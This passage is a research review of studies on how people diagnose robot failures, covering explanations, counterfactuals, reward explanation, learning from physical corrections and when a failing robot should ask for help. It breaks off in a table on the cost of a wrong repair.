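Violette and colleagues showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in a trash can. Before each video, people bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin flip, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The researchers scored perceived reliability from −5 to 5 by counting confidence as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin. The table shows how the average score changed after people saw one failure.

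| What the arm did | Kind of failure | Change in perceived reliability, with standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | Slip | −3.40 ± 0.84 |
| Froze for 15 seconds before grasping the bottle | Lapse | −2.46 ± 0.87 |
| Put a marker in a mug | Mistake | −1.68 ± 0.82 |
| Put a stapler in the trash | Mistake | −0.67 ± 0.84 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | Mistake | +0.19 ± 0.90 |

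The robot's reputation barely changed after it threw away the thermos, even though people who had bet on the robot learned they had lost two dollars. When asked whether the robot had put the plastic bottle in the trash, 42% of those who saw this video said yes, although the bottle was still on the table. Some of them may have mistaken the thermos for the bottle.

Only about 30 people saw each failure, and the evidence that the five failures had different effects is weak. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value was 0.068, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. If people do worry more about a robot that fumbles, as the results suggest, they may overlook wrong objectives. A robot with a wrong objective will often look like the one with the thermos, because it moves smoothly and finishes what it started.

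Violette and colleagues also asked whether the robot had "difficulty physically moving the water bottle", a question meant to identify slips. The answers of 95 people (29%) did not match the video they had seen, mostly because they said yes after a freeze or a mistake. Mismatches were rarer on the questions meant to identify lapses (13%) and mistakes (17%). The researchers suggest that people treat failures of planning or recognition as physical breakdowns. But a robot that picks up the stapler has not moved the bottle, so someone could also answer yes without thinking that anything was wrong with the arm.

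Some viewers distinguished the robot's ability from its objective without being asked to. One person who saw the stapler video believed in the robot's abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item". Some who saw the marker go into the mug attributed this to disobedience.

The robot had no fault in any of the videos. Participants did not know that a person was steering the arm by remote control to act out each failure. These judgements about the cause therefore could not be right or wrong, so the study shows how failures look to people but cannot show how well people diagnose them.

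Everyone then watched two successful attempts, after which 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. That confidence would be too high for the robot that always carries mugs to the left, because it also succeeds twice in a row if the rack stays on the left.

People can also see failures where there are none. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, with no experimenter present. The 49 people who used it experienced 43 errors and visibly reacted to 42 of them. But some also mistook three normal behaviours for errors. The researchers had designed two of these behaviours on purpose. The arm gripped cups tightly so that it would not lose them, and it took two at a time so that the coffee would not burn anyone's hand. Someone who sees it pick up two cups could reasonably conclude that it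 failed to separate them.

Other people caused errors themselves. People stepped in to help the robot after 44% of the errors, and some of them did the wrong thing. They did not realize their mistake and the robot could not detect it, so the robot got the blame.

Groups said something informative about what had gone wrong for 96% of the errors they experienced, compared with 15% for single users. One person thought the arm had not pressed hard enough to puncture the coffee capsule, which is a diagnosis of an execution error. Stiber and colleagues recorded whether such remarks were informative, but not whether they were correct.

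Two experiments did check people's unaided answers against a known cause. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people videos of two AI agents playing Space Invaders. One agent could not see its own ship. From the videos, 36 people picked out the flawed agent, compared with about 30 expected from guessing. None of them could say what the agent could not see. The researchers had chosen this flaw because it was hard to notice. They had first tried hiding other parts of the game, such as half of the screen, but those flaws were too easy to spot or hardly affected how the agent played.

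In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) asked five people which visual features, such as an object's shape or colour, mattered in tasks for a simulated robot arm. Nobody did better than chance. Two people selected too many features because they could not tell which ones would affect the robot. The other three selected too few because they did not imagine how the scene might vary. For example, if the task was to put an object on the blue pan, they selected the colour of the goal but not its shape, forgetting that the goal might not always be a pan. A designer who leaves a feature out of a reward function because it never varied in the lab makes the same mistake. The study's sample of five people is very small.

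### Movements that reveal a goal

A robot can make its failures easier to understand. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, studied robots whose hand cannot complete a movement, for instance because a cup is too heavy to lift. If the robot simply stops, an observer may not know whether it was trying to lift the cup, push it or knock it over. Their method makes the rest of the robot's body imitate the movement that the hand cannot make, for example by raising the elbow while the hand stays on the cup.

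To find such a movement, the software searches for the sequence of robot positions ξ₀, ξ₁, …, ξ_T that minimizes

c(ξ) + (1/λ) Σₜ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

while the hand stays where it got stuck and the robot hits nothing. The second term keeps the movement smooth, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The most reliable version of c adds up the following quantity for the elbow, the shoulder and the base:

d(v₁, v₂) = −‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖ (cos θ)ᵏ

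Here v₁ is the movement of that body part, v₂ is the movement the hand should have made, and θ is the angle between them. The cost is lowest for a large movement in the right direction, and a higher k makes direction matter more than size. The robot makes the movement quickly, returns more slowly, and does this three times.

In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot that could not lift a cup, open a locked cabinet, turn a locked door handle or push a shelf forwards or sideways. Half saw the expressive movements, and the other half saw the robot approach, get stuck, back off and try again. Of those who saw the repeated attempts, 60% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 95% of those who saw the expressive movements.

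People also got better at recognizing the cause, but the improvement was smaller. They considered five possible causes, and the true one had an average rank of 3.02 with repeated attempts and 1.98 with expressive movements. A random ordering would give an average of 3, so people who saw only repeated attempts did about as well as chance. Three of the other options were wrong: that the robot had broken down or crashed, that it did not know how to do the task, and that it was waiting for permission. The remaining option, that the robot was not strong enough, was nearly true, because a heavy cup and a weak arm produce the same failure. This may explain why the true cause still ranked only about second.

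Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover grasping or perception. It would not help with a wet mug that slides out of the fingers, or with the sink-clearing robot, which never gets stuck.

Acting out the intended movement might expose a wrong objective in a robot that gets stuck. If a robot told to open a pull door acts out a push, an observer can see what is wrong. The study shows that people can recognize a goal from a movement. But the robot had the right goal in all five tasks, so the study didn't test whether people notice when the goal is wrong.

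### Explanations in words

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which information a written explanation should contain. A simulated Fetch robot had to move an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It failed for one of six reasons, including a missing object, a hidden object, an object out of reach and an error in the controller.

The analysis covered 70 non-experts. Each diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more with either no explanation or one of four kinds of explanation. The shortest kind named only the failed action, as in "Robot could not find the object." Another added the context that the object was hidden from view. The last two also mentioned what the robot had done just before, such as scanning the objects around it.

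Explanations with context helped people diagnose failures significantly better than no explanation, and better than explanations that named only the failed action. Adding history also helped compared with no explanation. Context and history together worked best, and were especially valuable for failures inside the robot that left no visible trace in the scene. The benefits were less certain when people had to choose a remedy.

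These results provide little evidence of how well people can diagnose failures themselves, because an explanation with context already contains the robot's diagnosis. Someone who reads that the object is hidden from view only has to find the matching entry in a list of causes. The study does show that people can understand and use a correct explanation, which is useful to know if a homeowner has to help a stuck robot.

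Das and colleagues also exclude wrong objectives from the study. They state that they assume the robot's plan is sound, so in every failure the robot has the right objective and something prevents it from succeeding.

In a second experiment with 41 people, a neural network generated the explanations. They helped about as much as the handwritten ones, even though the failures took place in an office and the network had been trained only on kitchens.

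Das and Chernova (2021), in *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, extended this work to more reasons why a robot cannot pick something up. Their software lists the objects in an image with their properties and positions, for example that a credit card is underneath a newspaper. It then ranks these facts by how well they account for the failure and includes only the highest-ranked ones in the explanation.

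In one study, 90 people diagnosed 16 robot failures without explanations and then 16 more with one of five kinds of explanation or none. Overall, ranked explanations improved people's diagnoses more than unranked lists of every fact about the object, which tended to obscure the cause. When several objects were in the way, ranked explanations helped significantly only if the researchers supplied a correct description of the scene. Automatically generated explanations did not help significantly, probably because the software missed some of the obstacles.

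### Showing what would have changed the outcome

An explanation can also be *counterfactual*, meaning that it shows how the robot would have behaved in a slightly different situation. In the Space Invaders study, a neural network altered an image of the game just enough to make the agent choose a different action. For the agent that could not see its own ship, the altered images never moved the ship, which was a clue that the ship's position did not influence the agent's choices.

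Thirty people saw 20 such examples, ten for each agent. Afterwards, 27 of them picked out the flawed agent, up from 17. No one had been able to name the flaw from the videos, but 60% could after seeing the examples. The improvement may not be due to the images alone, because the program also showed people a chart of their own answers about which objects each agent paid attention to. Some said the chart had influenced them most.

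Another thirty people saw real images from earlier games in which the agent had chosen a different action. The software searched 25 million images for the closest match, but that match was often very different from the situation in question. After these examples, 14 people picked out the flawed agent, down from 19, and 17% could name the flaw, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Olson and colleagues conclude that "No explanation is better than a bad explanation", although the drop from 19 to 14 could be due to chance.

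Yet everyone in both groups said the explanations were useful, so people's opinion of an explanation is a poor measure of whether it helps them find the fault.

Peng and colleagues brought the idea closer to robots. In their example, a household robot crashes when told to fetch a mug, because the mug is made of glass and the robot trained only on ceramic and metal ones. The user shows the robot what it should have done. The software then looks for the smallest number of changes to the scene that would have made the policy act in the same way:

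minimize the number of changed features, subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε at every step t

Here aₜʰ is the user's action, aₜᶜᶠ is the policy's action in the changed scene, and ε is a small tolerance. If changing the mug from glass to ceramic is enough, the software shows the user the robot succeeding with a ceramic mug.

Twenty people each judged twelve simulated failures, first from the robot's behaviour alone and then again after seeing the counterfactual. Their second answers identified the changed feature significantly more often in all three simulated environments. The improvement was largest for a robot arm whose objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing the same failure twice. The software also had perfect demonstrations and could try every possible change to the scene, neither of which is realistic in a cluttered kitchen.

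The study also tested whether people would reject a change that did not suit their goal. Sometimes the researchers told participants that their goal was to reach, for example, the blue object, and then showed the robot succeeding with a red one. Participants correctly said in 79% of these cases that colour mattered to their goal. They were significantly more likely to say that colour did not matter when the goal was to reach any object.

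This is close to the distinction between a perception error and a wrong objective. If the owner of the glass mug doesn't care what mugs are made of, the robot needs to learn that glass mugs are mugs too, but if the owner thinks of the object as a cup, the robot should not fetch it even if it recognizes it perfectly. So people can often tell the two apart once someone has pointed out the relevant feature. But the researchers had told participants what to want, and real users may be less sure. The failures also came only from changes in the scene or the goal, never from a weak grip.

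Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *ACTER*, changed the agent's actions instead of the scene. Their software looks at the last few actions before a simulated car crashes and searches for a different sequence A* that avoids the crash:

F(A*(x) | P) = 0

F is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, x is the situation a few steps earlier, and P is what the other cars actually did. The software gives preference to sequences that change few actions, change them only slightly, make the changes as late as possible, and would probably still work if the other cars behaved differently.

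Sixty people studied ten crashes with explanations and then judged nine new ones without any. One group had received full explanations, while the other had been told only which action to change, not what to do instead. The two groups identified the right action to change in 42.6% and 42.2% of the new crashes, and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.0% and 18.5%. The full explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy, but the group that received them was significantly more confident that they understood the agent. Every participant received some explanation, so the results can't be used to tell whether either kind was better than none.

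This test is harder than the one Das and colleagues used. People had to learn something general about the agent and apply it to new crashes without help, as a robot's owner would have to if the robot failed and gave no explanation.

Even a perfect explanation of this kind could point to the wrong repair, because knowing what would have prevented a failure does not necessarily reveal its cause. For example, the mug would have reached the rack if the sink-clearing robot had kept its gripper closed for another two seconds. This is true, but it suggests that the release was mistimed, when the fault is in the reward.

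### Explaining the reward

A more direct approach is to tell people what the robot's reward function contains. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguish two ways of doing this. A robot can list the features of its reward and their weights, perhaps only the most important ones or a simplified version. Or it can demonstrate behaviour that scores well or badly and leave people to infer the reward. They expect lists to work better for simple rewards and demonstrations for complex ones. They propose an experiment to test this but report no results.

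It also proposes ways to measure whether someone has understood a reward. In one method, researchers ask people to describe how the robot makes decisions, then compare the features and relative weights mentioned with the real ones. The score is the number of items that appear on both lists, divided by the number that appear on either. Suppose the sink-clearing robot's reward counts items that leave the sink and includes a small penalty for grip force. Someone who thinks it counts mugs in the rack, with the same small penalty, gets only the grip force penalty right. They get the other feature wrong, and so also the comparison between the two weights. The two lists contain five different items, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2.

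Another method asks people to demonstrate the best possible behaviour under the robot's reward. The score is

1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξᴴ)) / R(ξ*)

where R(ξ*) is the highest reward that the robot could earn and R(ξᴴ) is the reward for the person's demonstration. This method can miss a complete misunderstanding. If there is one mug in the sink, a person who thinks that the robot wants to fill the rack will put the mug in the rack. That also empties the sink, so the demonstration earns the maximum and scores 1, ignoring the grip penalty. The misunderstanding shows up only when the two goals call for different behaviour. Suppose the sink is full and the person has one minute. Dropping mugs on the counter might clear ten of them, while carrying them to the rack might clear only five. The person's score would then be 1 − (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5.

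In one of Sanneman and Shah's other two methods, people pick the relevant features from a list. In the other, they choose the best of several attempts, which has the same weakness unless at least one attempt serves the robot's goal but not the person's.

Demonstrations are also easy to misread, as the Franka arm study by Merker and colleagues showed. Some participants still preferred watching the robot's motion to the other kinds of request, because it gave them a concrete movement to correct.

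### Noticing that an explanation is wrong

Most of these experiments gave people correct explanations and measured how much they helped. In practice, the software that writes an explanation can be wrong, and then people need to notice the error. Using a correct explanation and noticing a wrong one are different skills, and a test of one can be misleading about the other.

Suppose software explains 100 robot failures and gives the right cause for 80 of them. A trusting person accepts every explanation, while a sceptical person accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones. The table uses these invented figures to show what each person would end up believing, and what would happen if the software were right only 40 times.

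| Person | Right explanations out of 100 | Right cause accepted | Wrong cause accepted | Explanation rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 80 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 80 | 72 | 10 | 18 |
| Trusting | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Sceptical | 40 | 36 | 30 | 34 |

In an experiment that used only correct explanations, the trusting person would score 100% and the sceptical person 90%, even though the trusting person believes twice as many wrong diagnoses.

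Das and Chernova found this problem by accident. One of their comparison groups received explanations from an older method that could express only a few causes, all related to where objects were. When a failure had a different cause, such as an object being fragile, the explanations made people's understanding worse. Participants could see a picture of the scene, so they might have noticed that the explanation did not fit, but many apparently did not.

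The confusing images in the Space Invaders study had a milder effect. Nine people picked the wrong agent before the explanations and nine did afterward, while the number who said they could not tell rose from two to seven. On balance, the bad explanations made people unsure rather than confidently wrong, which may be better if a wrong diagnosis would lead to an expensive repair.

The 79% in the study by Peng and colleagues is only weak evidence that people can spot a wrong explanation, because the counterfactuals in that study were accurate. The robot would have succeeded with the red object. Participants noticed that the change did not suit their goal, which they could check because the researchers had just told them the goal. They could not have checked a claim about the inside of the robot in the same way, such as a claim that it had misread a force sensor.

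It may therefore help if an explanation makes a claim people can check. If a robot reports that it dropped the mug because its grip was too weak, and the report is true, its fingers should have stayed closed while the mug slid out. A person who saw the fingers open first has good reason to doubt the report. An explanation that only names a cause gives people less to check. Gajcin and Dusparic found that an explanation can increase people's confidence without improving their answers.

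Wrong explanations have probably become a bigger problem since the earlier experiments. The network that Das and colleagues trained in 2021 covered only six causes, yet on average it produced exactly the right explanation for only 82% of the failures in the new environment. General-purpose vision-language models can now write a fluent explanation of almost any failure, even when they are wrong, as Pixtral was about the hidden object. A person who also couldn't see that object would have had little reason to doubt an explanation that blamed the gripper.

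### Wrong objectives and execution errors in one test

To find out whether people can tell a wrong objective from an execution error, an experiment has to include both. The table shows what people had to judge in nine of the studies.

| Study | What went wrong | Wrong objective? | Execution error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, 2018 | The object was too heavy, locked or fixed in place | No | No, because the task was beyond the robot's abilities |
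| Das and colleagues, 2021 | Six causes inside and outside the robot | No | Yes |
| Das and Chernova, 2021 | The position or a property of an object prevented a grasp | No | No |
| Olson and colleagues, 2021 | The agent could not see its own ship | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | The scene or the user's goal had changed | Yes | No |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024 | A trained driving policy crashed | Not identified | Not identified |
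| Violette and colleagues, 2026 | The arm fumbled, froze, or moved the wrong object | Possibly | Yes |
| Stiber and colleagues, 2026 | The arm dropped things or skipped steps | No | Yes |
| Merker and colleagues, 2026 | The robot had learned to neglect a goal | Yes | No |

None of the nine studies clearly includes both wrong objectives and execution errors. Violette and colleagues come closest, because their robot that throws away a stapler might have had a wrong objective, misidentified the stapler or misunderstood the instruction. They did not specify which. They asked people what the robot had done and how reliable it seemed, but not why it had failed.

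The 2026 studies fill some gaps in the earlier work. The explanation experiments from 2018 to 2024 all used simulated robots, simulated cars or games. Violette and colleagues filmed a real arm and gave people a financial reason to judge it carefully. Stiber and colleagues observed people who had come for coffee rather than to diagnose failures. Merker and colleagues had people correct a real arm that had learned the wrong reward. But of the three, only Merker and colleagues tested explanations, and those explanations always named the right feature.

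A direct test could use the two kitchen robots that drop the mug. Researchers would train one robot to clear the sink, give the other slippery fingers, and show participants attempts by both in which the mug lands on the counter. They would ask participants whether each robot needs a new reward or a new gripper. Some participants would receive a correct explanation, some a wrong one and some none.

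People who answered correctly might only have noticed whether the gripper opened, so the researchers would also need attempts without that clue. For example, they could train a third robot with a reward that penalizes a firm grip too heavily. Mugs would slip out of its closed fingers, just as they do with the slippery-fingered robot, and people would have to ask for another trial or to see the reward before they could choose a repair.

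## What a wrong diagnosis does to the repair

An engineer who misdiagnoses why a robot dropped a mug may retrain the robot when it only had a weak grip, or improve its grip when it had the wrong objective. Either way, the original fault remains, though the repair sometimes appears to have worked. The repair can also make the robot worse.

### Two misdirected repairs

Suppose the kitchen robot's reward is correct, including its small penalty for grip force. The fingertips have worn smooth, and wet mugs slip out at the usual grip of 12 newtons. An engineer blames the grip penalty, removes it and retrains the robot. The new reward doesn't discourage a hard squeeze, so the robot may start squeezing everything as hard as it can. Thin glasses that it used to handle well would then crack, and wet mugs would still slip if the fingertips were smooth enough.

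If the harder squeeze holds the wet mugs, the repair will look like a success. The fingertips will keep wearing down, and the cracked glasses will look like a separate problem. Retraining in simulation could miss the fault, because simulated fingertips don't wear down unless someone programs them to.

Now suppose the robot's objective is to empty the sink. Of every ten mugs it picks up, three slip back into the sink and seven reach the counter. An engineer fits rubber fingertips, and all ten now reach the counter. The robot's reward and its count of successful grasps both rise from seven to ten. But the owner wanted the mugs in the rack, and there are still none there and three more on the counter. An engineer who judged the repair by either number would conclude that it had worked.

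### Changing a reward that worked

The best evidence that specialists alter sound rewards comes from an experiment in a small simulated world. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train an agent that has to find food and water. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of time steps on which it isn't hungry. Participants could choose the reward function, the learning algorithm and its settings.

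A reward of one point for each step without hunger would have been enough, because every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties. In 53% of cases, the reward they submitted was wrong for at least one arrangement of food and water, meaning an agent that maximized it would not do the task as well as possible. One participant rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, so the agent could maximize its reward by standing at the water and drinking forever.

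Some participants also abandoned good rewards. One tried a reward that led to a total score of about 138,000 when Booth and colleagues tested it with a standard algorithm, then submitted another that led to about 1,000. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easier layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

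A poor result can also come from the training settings. In a separate experiment, the same reward function led to an average total score of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 with one value of γ, the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with another. Someone who saw only the lower scores might rewrite the reward when changing γ would have been enough.

These participants were not repairing a broken robot, and many added rewards out of habit or to speed up learning. The study shows how readily specialists change a reward that works, but not how often they do so because they have misdiagnosed a mechanical fault. Well-documented cases of misdiagnosis on physical robots seem to be very scarce. A convincing case would need to record the first diagnosis, the repair that followed and a later test that revealed the true cause, and companies have little reason to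 publish their wrong guesses. The case of the coffee robot in the university hallway comes close, because people tried to help it and did the wrong thing, but they were users stepping in briefly, not engineers choosing a repair.

### When a push changes the objective

A robot that learns from corrections can mistake an execution error for a wrong objective without an engineer being involved. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, explain that robots have usually treated a person's push as a disturbance and returned to their original behaviour once the person let go. They propose treating the push as evidence about what the person wants. That works if the person is correcting a wrong objective, but if they are making up for a mechanical fault, the robot changes an objective that was right.

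Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, give the usual update rule:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

Here θ̂ is the robot's current set of weights and θ̂′ is the new set. Φ(ξ_R) is the total of each feature along the planned path, Φ(ξ_H) is the total along the path after the push, and α sets how fast the robot learns. The weights measure cost, so the robot avoids whatever has a positive weight. The software calculates ξ_H by bending the planned path in the direction of the push, without comparing the push with where the arm actually was.

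Suppose the robot plans to carry a full mug 20 centimetres above the counter, as its owner wants, but a worn shoulder joint lets the arm sag to 15. The owner pushes the arm back up to 20. The software bends the planned path upwards, as though the owner had asked for 25.

If the software measures height at ten points along the path, the planned total is 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 metres. Say the push raises four of the points by 5 centimetres, for a new total of 2.2. With a weight of 0.3 on height and α = 0.5, the new weight is

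0.3 − 0.5 × (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.2

Two more such pushes bring the weight to 0, and a fourth brings it to −0.1, so the robot now prefers to carry mugs high. These figures are invented, but the direction of the error follows from the rule.

The owner may be satisfied for a while, because the robot now plans a path at 25 centimetres, the sagging arm carries the mug at 20, and the pushes stop. But the new weight also applies to empty mugs, which make the arm sag less, so the robot carries them too high. If a technician later replaces the joint, the robot will carry everything too high, and the owner may well blame the new joint.

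### Learning less from a push that makes no sense

Bobu and colleagues developed their method for a related problem, in which the person cares about something missing from the robot's list of features. In their example, a woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

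Their remedy is to check whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change that the robot noticed. If the woman had wanted the arm closer to the table, she could have pushed it straight down with less effort. The software calculates the smallest push u\* that would have changed the features by the same amount, then compares it with the actual push u_H:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u_H‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

In this formula, k is the number of joints the push can act on, and the squared terms measure effort. For an arm with seven joints, a push with an effort of 30 gives β̂ = 3.5 if the most efficient push would have taken 29, but only 0.125 if it would have taken 2. A high β̂ suggests the person meant to change a feature the robot knows about.

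To interpret these values, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew and measured how β̂ was distributed for relevant and irrelevant ones. The robot then uses the same update rule as before, but multiplies the change by a number w between 0 and 1 that rises with the probability that the push was relevant:

θ̂′ = θ̂ − αw(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

With w = 0.1, the push in the mug example would lower the weight on height only from 0.3 to 0.29.

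Twelve people tried both rules on a real arm that carried a cup. The arm held the cup either too high or at an angle, and for each problem the robot had the necessary feature in one task and lacked it in another. The new rule brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to what participants had been asked to teach when the feature was missing, and the two rules did about equally well when it was present. Participants also noticed less unwanted learning with the new rule. But they did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because a robot that ignores a push doesn't learn what the push was for.

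In this study, the cup tilted because the researchers had given the robot the wrong weights, although the tilt looks like the result of a bad grasp. None of the tasks included a mechanical fault, so the results don't show whether the method would leave a correct objective unchanged when someone pushes the robot to compensate for such a fault.

The method probably would not work for the sagging arm. It checks whether any objective the robot can represent would explain the push, and "carry the mug higher" explains it very well. Pushing straight up is close to the most efficient way to raise the path, so β̂ would be high and the robot would make almost the full, mistaken update to its objective.

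*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the work, shows the same weakness. In it, 12 people guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from their bodies. The robot's objectives covered the laptop and the table but not the person. From one starting position, the robot correctly found that none of its objectives explained the motions. From another, some of the motions that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and from one such motion the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Taking all 12 motions together lowered that confidence, because the others had ignored the laptop. More pushes would not help the sagging arm in this way, because they would all be upwards.

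The engineer could also check the log. If the arm was 5 centimetres below its commanded path before anyone touched it, that suggests a fault in the joint. Another check is to show the owner a simulation of the planned motion. If the owner would change nothing in the simulation but still pushes the real arm, the plan is probably fine and the arm isn't following it.

### Newer work on corrections

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try to make corrections less ambiguous. Merker and colleagues estimate separately for each feature how reliable the person's teaching is, whereas the 2018 rule mainly judges whether a push concerns something the robot knows about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from the same kind of detection and studies how the robot should then find out what the person wants. It assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features.

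Moving objects instead of the robot's arm, as Ngui and colleagues propose, also lets people teach preferences that depend on an object's condition. In one of their tests, the robot had to avoid a laptop while carrying an open cup but not while carrying a closed one. The model from earlier work learned the same rule for both cups because it had no information about whether a cup was open. Two of the new models learned almost perfectly that the robot didn't need to avoid the laptop when the cup was closed. The researchers haven't yet tested how people would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

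All this work still treats a correction as information about what the person wants, but people often correct a robot that doesn't need correcting. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a real robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm at any time. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the rest.

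People corrected the better robot in 9.8% of the attempts that would have succeeded anyway, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. The better robot received about five unnecessary pushes per person, and the worse one about one for every three people. People differed a great deal, so a few of them may account for much of the gap. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble. If so, repairing a robot's hardware could lead people to give it more misleading pushes.

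Missing corrections can also mislead a learning method. People failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's impending failures and 2.8% of the better robot's. A method that treats a lack of correction as approval would count those failures as correct behaviour.

Half of the arm's planned failures would have put the shape in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half would have missed the holes altogether. The first kind looks like a wrong objective or a perception error, and the second looks like poor aim. People corrected both by pushing the arm towards the right hole, so a robot that learned from those pushes alone could not distinguish the two kinds of failure.

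### Inability mistaken for preference

Demonstrations can mislead a robot in a similar way if the person can't do what they want to show. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee upright. Coordinating the joints is hard, and the best this person can do is keep the cup from turning over completely. A robot that assumes the person could have kept the cup level will conclude that they wanted to spill the coffee.

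Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call the options that a person could have chosen their *choice set*. Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging hides the cheaper pack from notice. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packs will infer a taste for flashy packaging. The probability of a choice c under a reward r is

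P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)), with the sum over all options c′ in C

The choice set C appears only in the sum. If the robot adds options to C that the person never had, it judges the person against things they couldn't do.

Suppose a mug can tilt by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, but with the joystick the owner can only manage 60 or 80. They want the mug upright, so they demonstrate 60. The robot considers two equally likely rewards. One loses a point for every 20 degrees of tilt, and the other gains a point. With β = 1, its conclusion depends on what it thinks the owner could have done:

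| Options the robot thinks the owner had | Probability that the owner wants the mug upright |
|---|---|
| All five tilts | 0.12 |
| 60 and 80 degrees, the real options | 0.73 |
| Only 60 degrees | 0.50 |

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates the person's ability can at worst become certain of the wrong reward and do the opposite of what the person wants, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. They therefore recommend underestimating. Their method compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same motion with small random errors or with fewer joystick commands.

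Ten students tested the new method on a real arm. In one task, the controls also tilted the cup when a student moved the arm across the table. A standard method assumed the students could demonstrate any motion, so it learned to copy the tilt. The new method learned rewards closer to the true ones, and the students preferred it.

However, this method could misread a person who wants to tilt a mug, perhaps to drain water from it. If the robot compares the demonstration only with clumsier motions that tilt the mug further, keeping the mug upright will seem a likely aim. The proof shows that underestimating never rules out what the person wants, but it doesn't show that the robot will pick that aim.

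Freedman and colleagues give advice that sounds like the opposite, which is to assume that people have many options. They simulated people and robots in small grid worlds and measured how much reward the robot lost by assuming the wrong choice set. When the robot assumed too many options but the person could still choose the best one, the robot did slightly better on average than with the right choice set. When the best option was one that the robot wrongly assumed the person had, as with the coffee, the robot lost 0.228 on average. The average loss was largest, at 2.059, when the robot also failed to consider some of the person's real options. The person's choice could then be the worst option the robot considered, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

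The two recommendations are consistent. Assuming too many options does little harm if the person can demonstrate what they want, but it is risky if they can't. It is therefore better to assume fewer options for someone who is struggling with a joystick.

### When to ask before repairing

Whether a robot should act on an uncertain diagnosis depends on how much extra work a mistake would cause. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna work this out for a robot that can either carry out a repair or first ask a person what went wrong. They measure work in retries. A correct repair counts as 1, a wrong one as 10 more than that because someone has to undo it and start over, and a question as 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% and names a wrong cause 5%.

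If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost of acting on it is

1 × p + 11 × (1 − p) = 11 − 10p

After an unhelpful answer, the robot has to fall back on its own diagnosis, so the expected cost of asking is

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

Acting and asking have the same average cost when the robot's diagnosis is right about 59% of the time (p ≈ 0.59). A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because acting costs 7.0 on average and asking costs 5.4. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8. If a question costs 1, asking has the lower average cost up to an accuracy of 82%, and if a question costs 10, acting has the lower average cost at any accuracy.

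The six vision-language models in the study did not follow this logic. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, even when told that a question cost 10, and Llama-3.2 asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when a question cost 1.

The benefit of asking also depends on whether the robot interprets the answer correctly. Qwen chose the right cause 79% of the time when the person used the same words as its list of causes, but only 54% of the time when the person described what they had seen, for example that the object "kept sliding right out of the fingers". With 54% accuracy and the costs above, asking would cost about 3 + 1 + 0.46 × 10 = 8.6. A robot whose own diagnosis was right 40% of the time would do better to act on it, at a cost of 7.0.

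A wrong repair may cost far more than 10 retries if it changes the robot's objective. For an extra cost of C, and with the other figures unchanged, asking pays when the robot's accuracy is below

p\* = 1 − (3/C + 0.05) / 0.85

| Extra cost of a wrong repair | Ask if accuracy is below |
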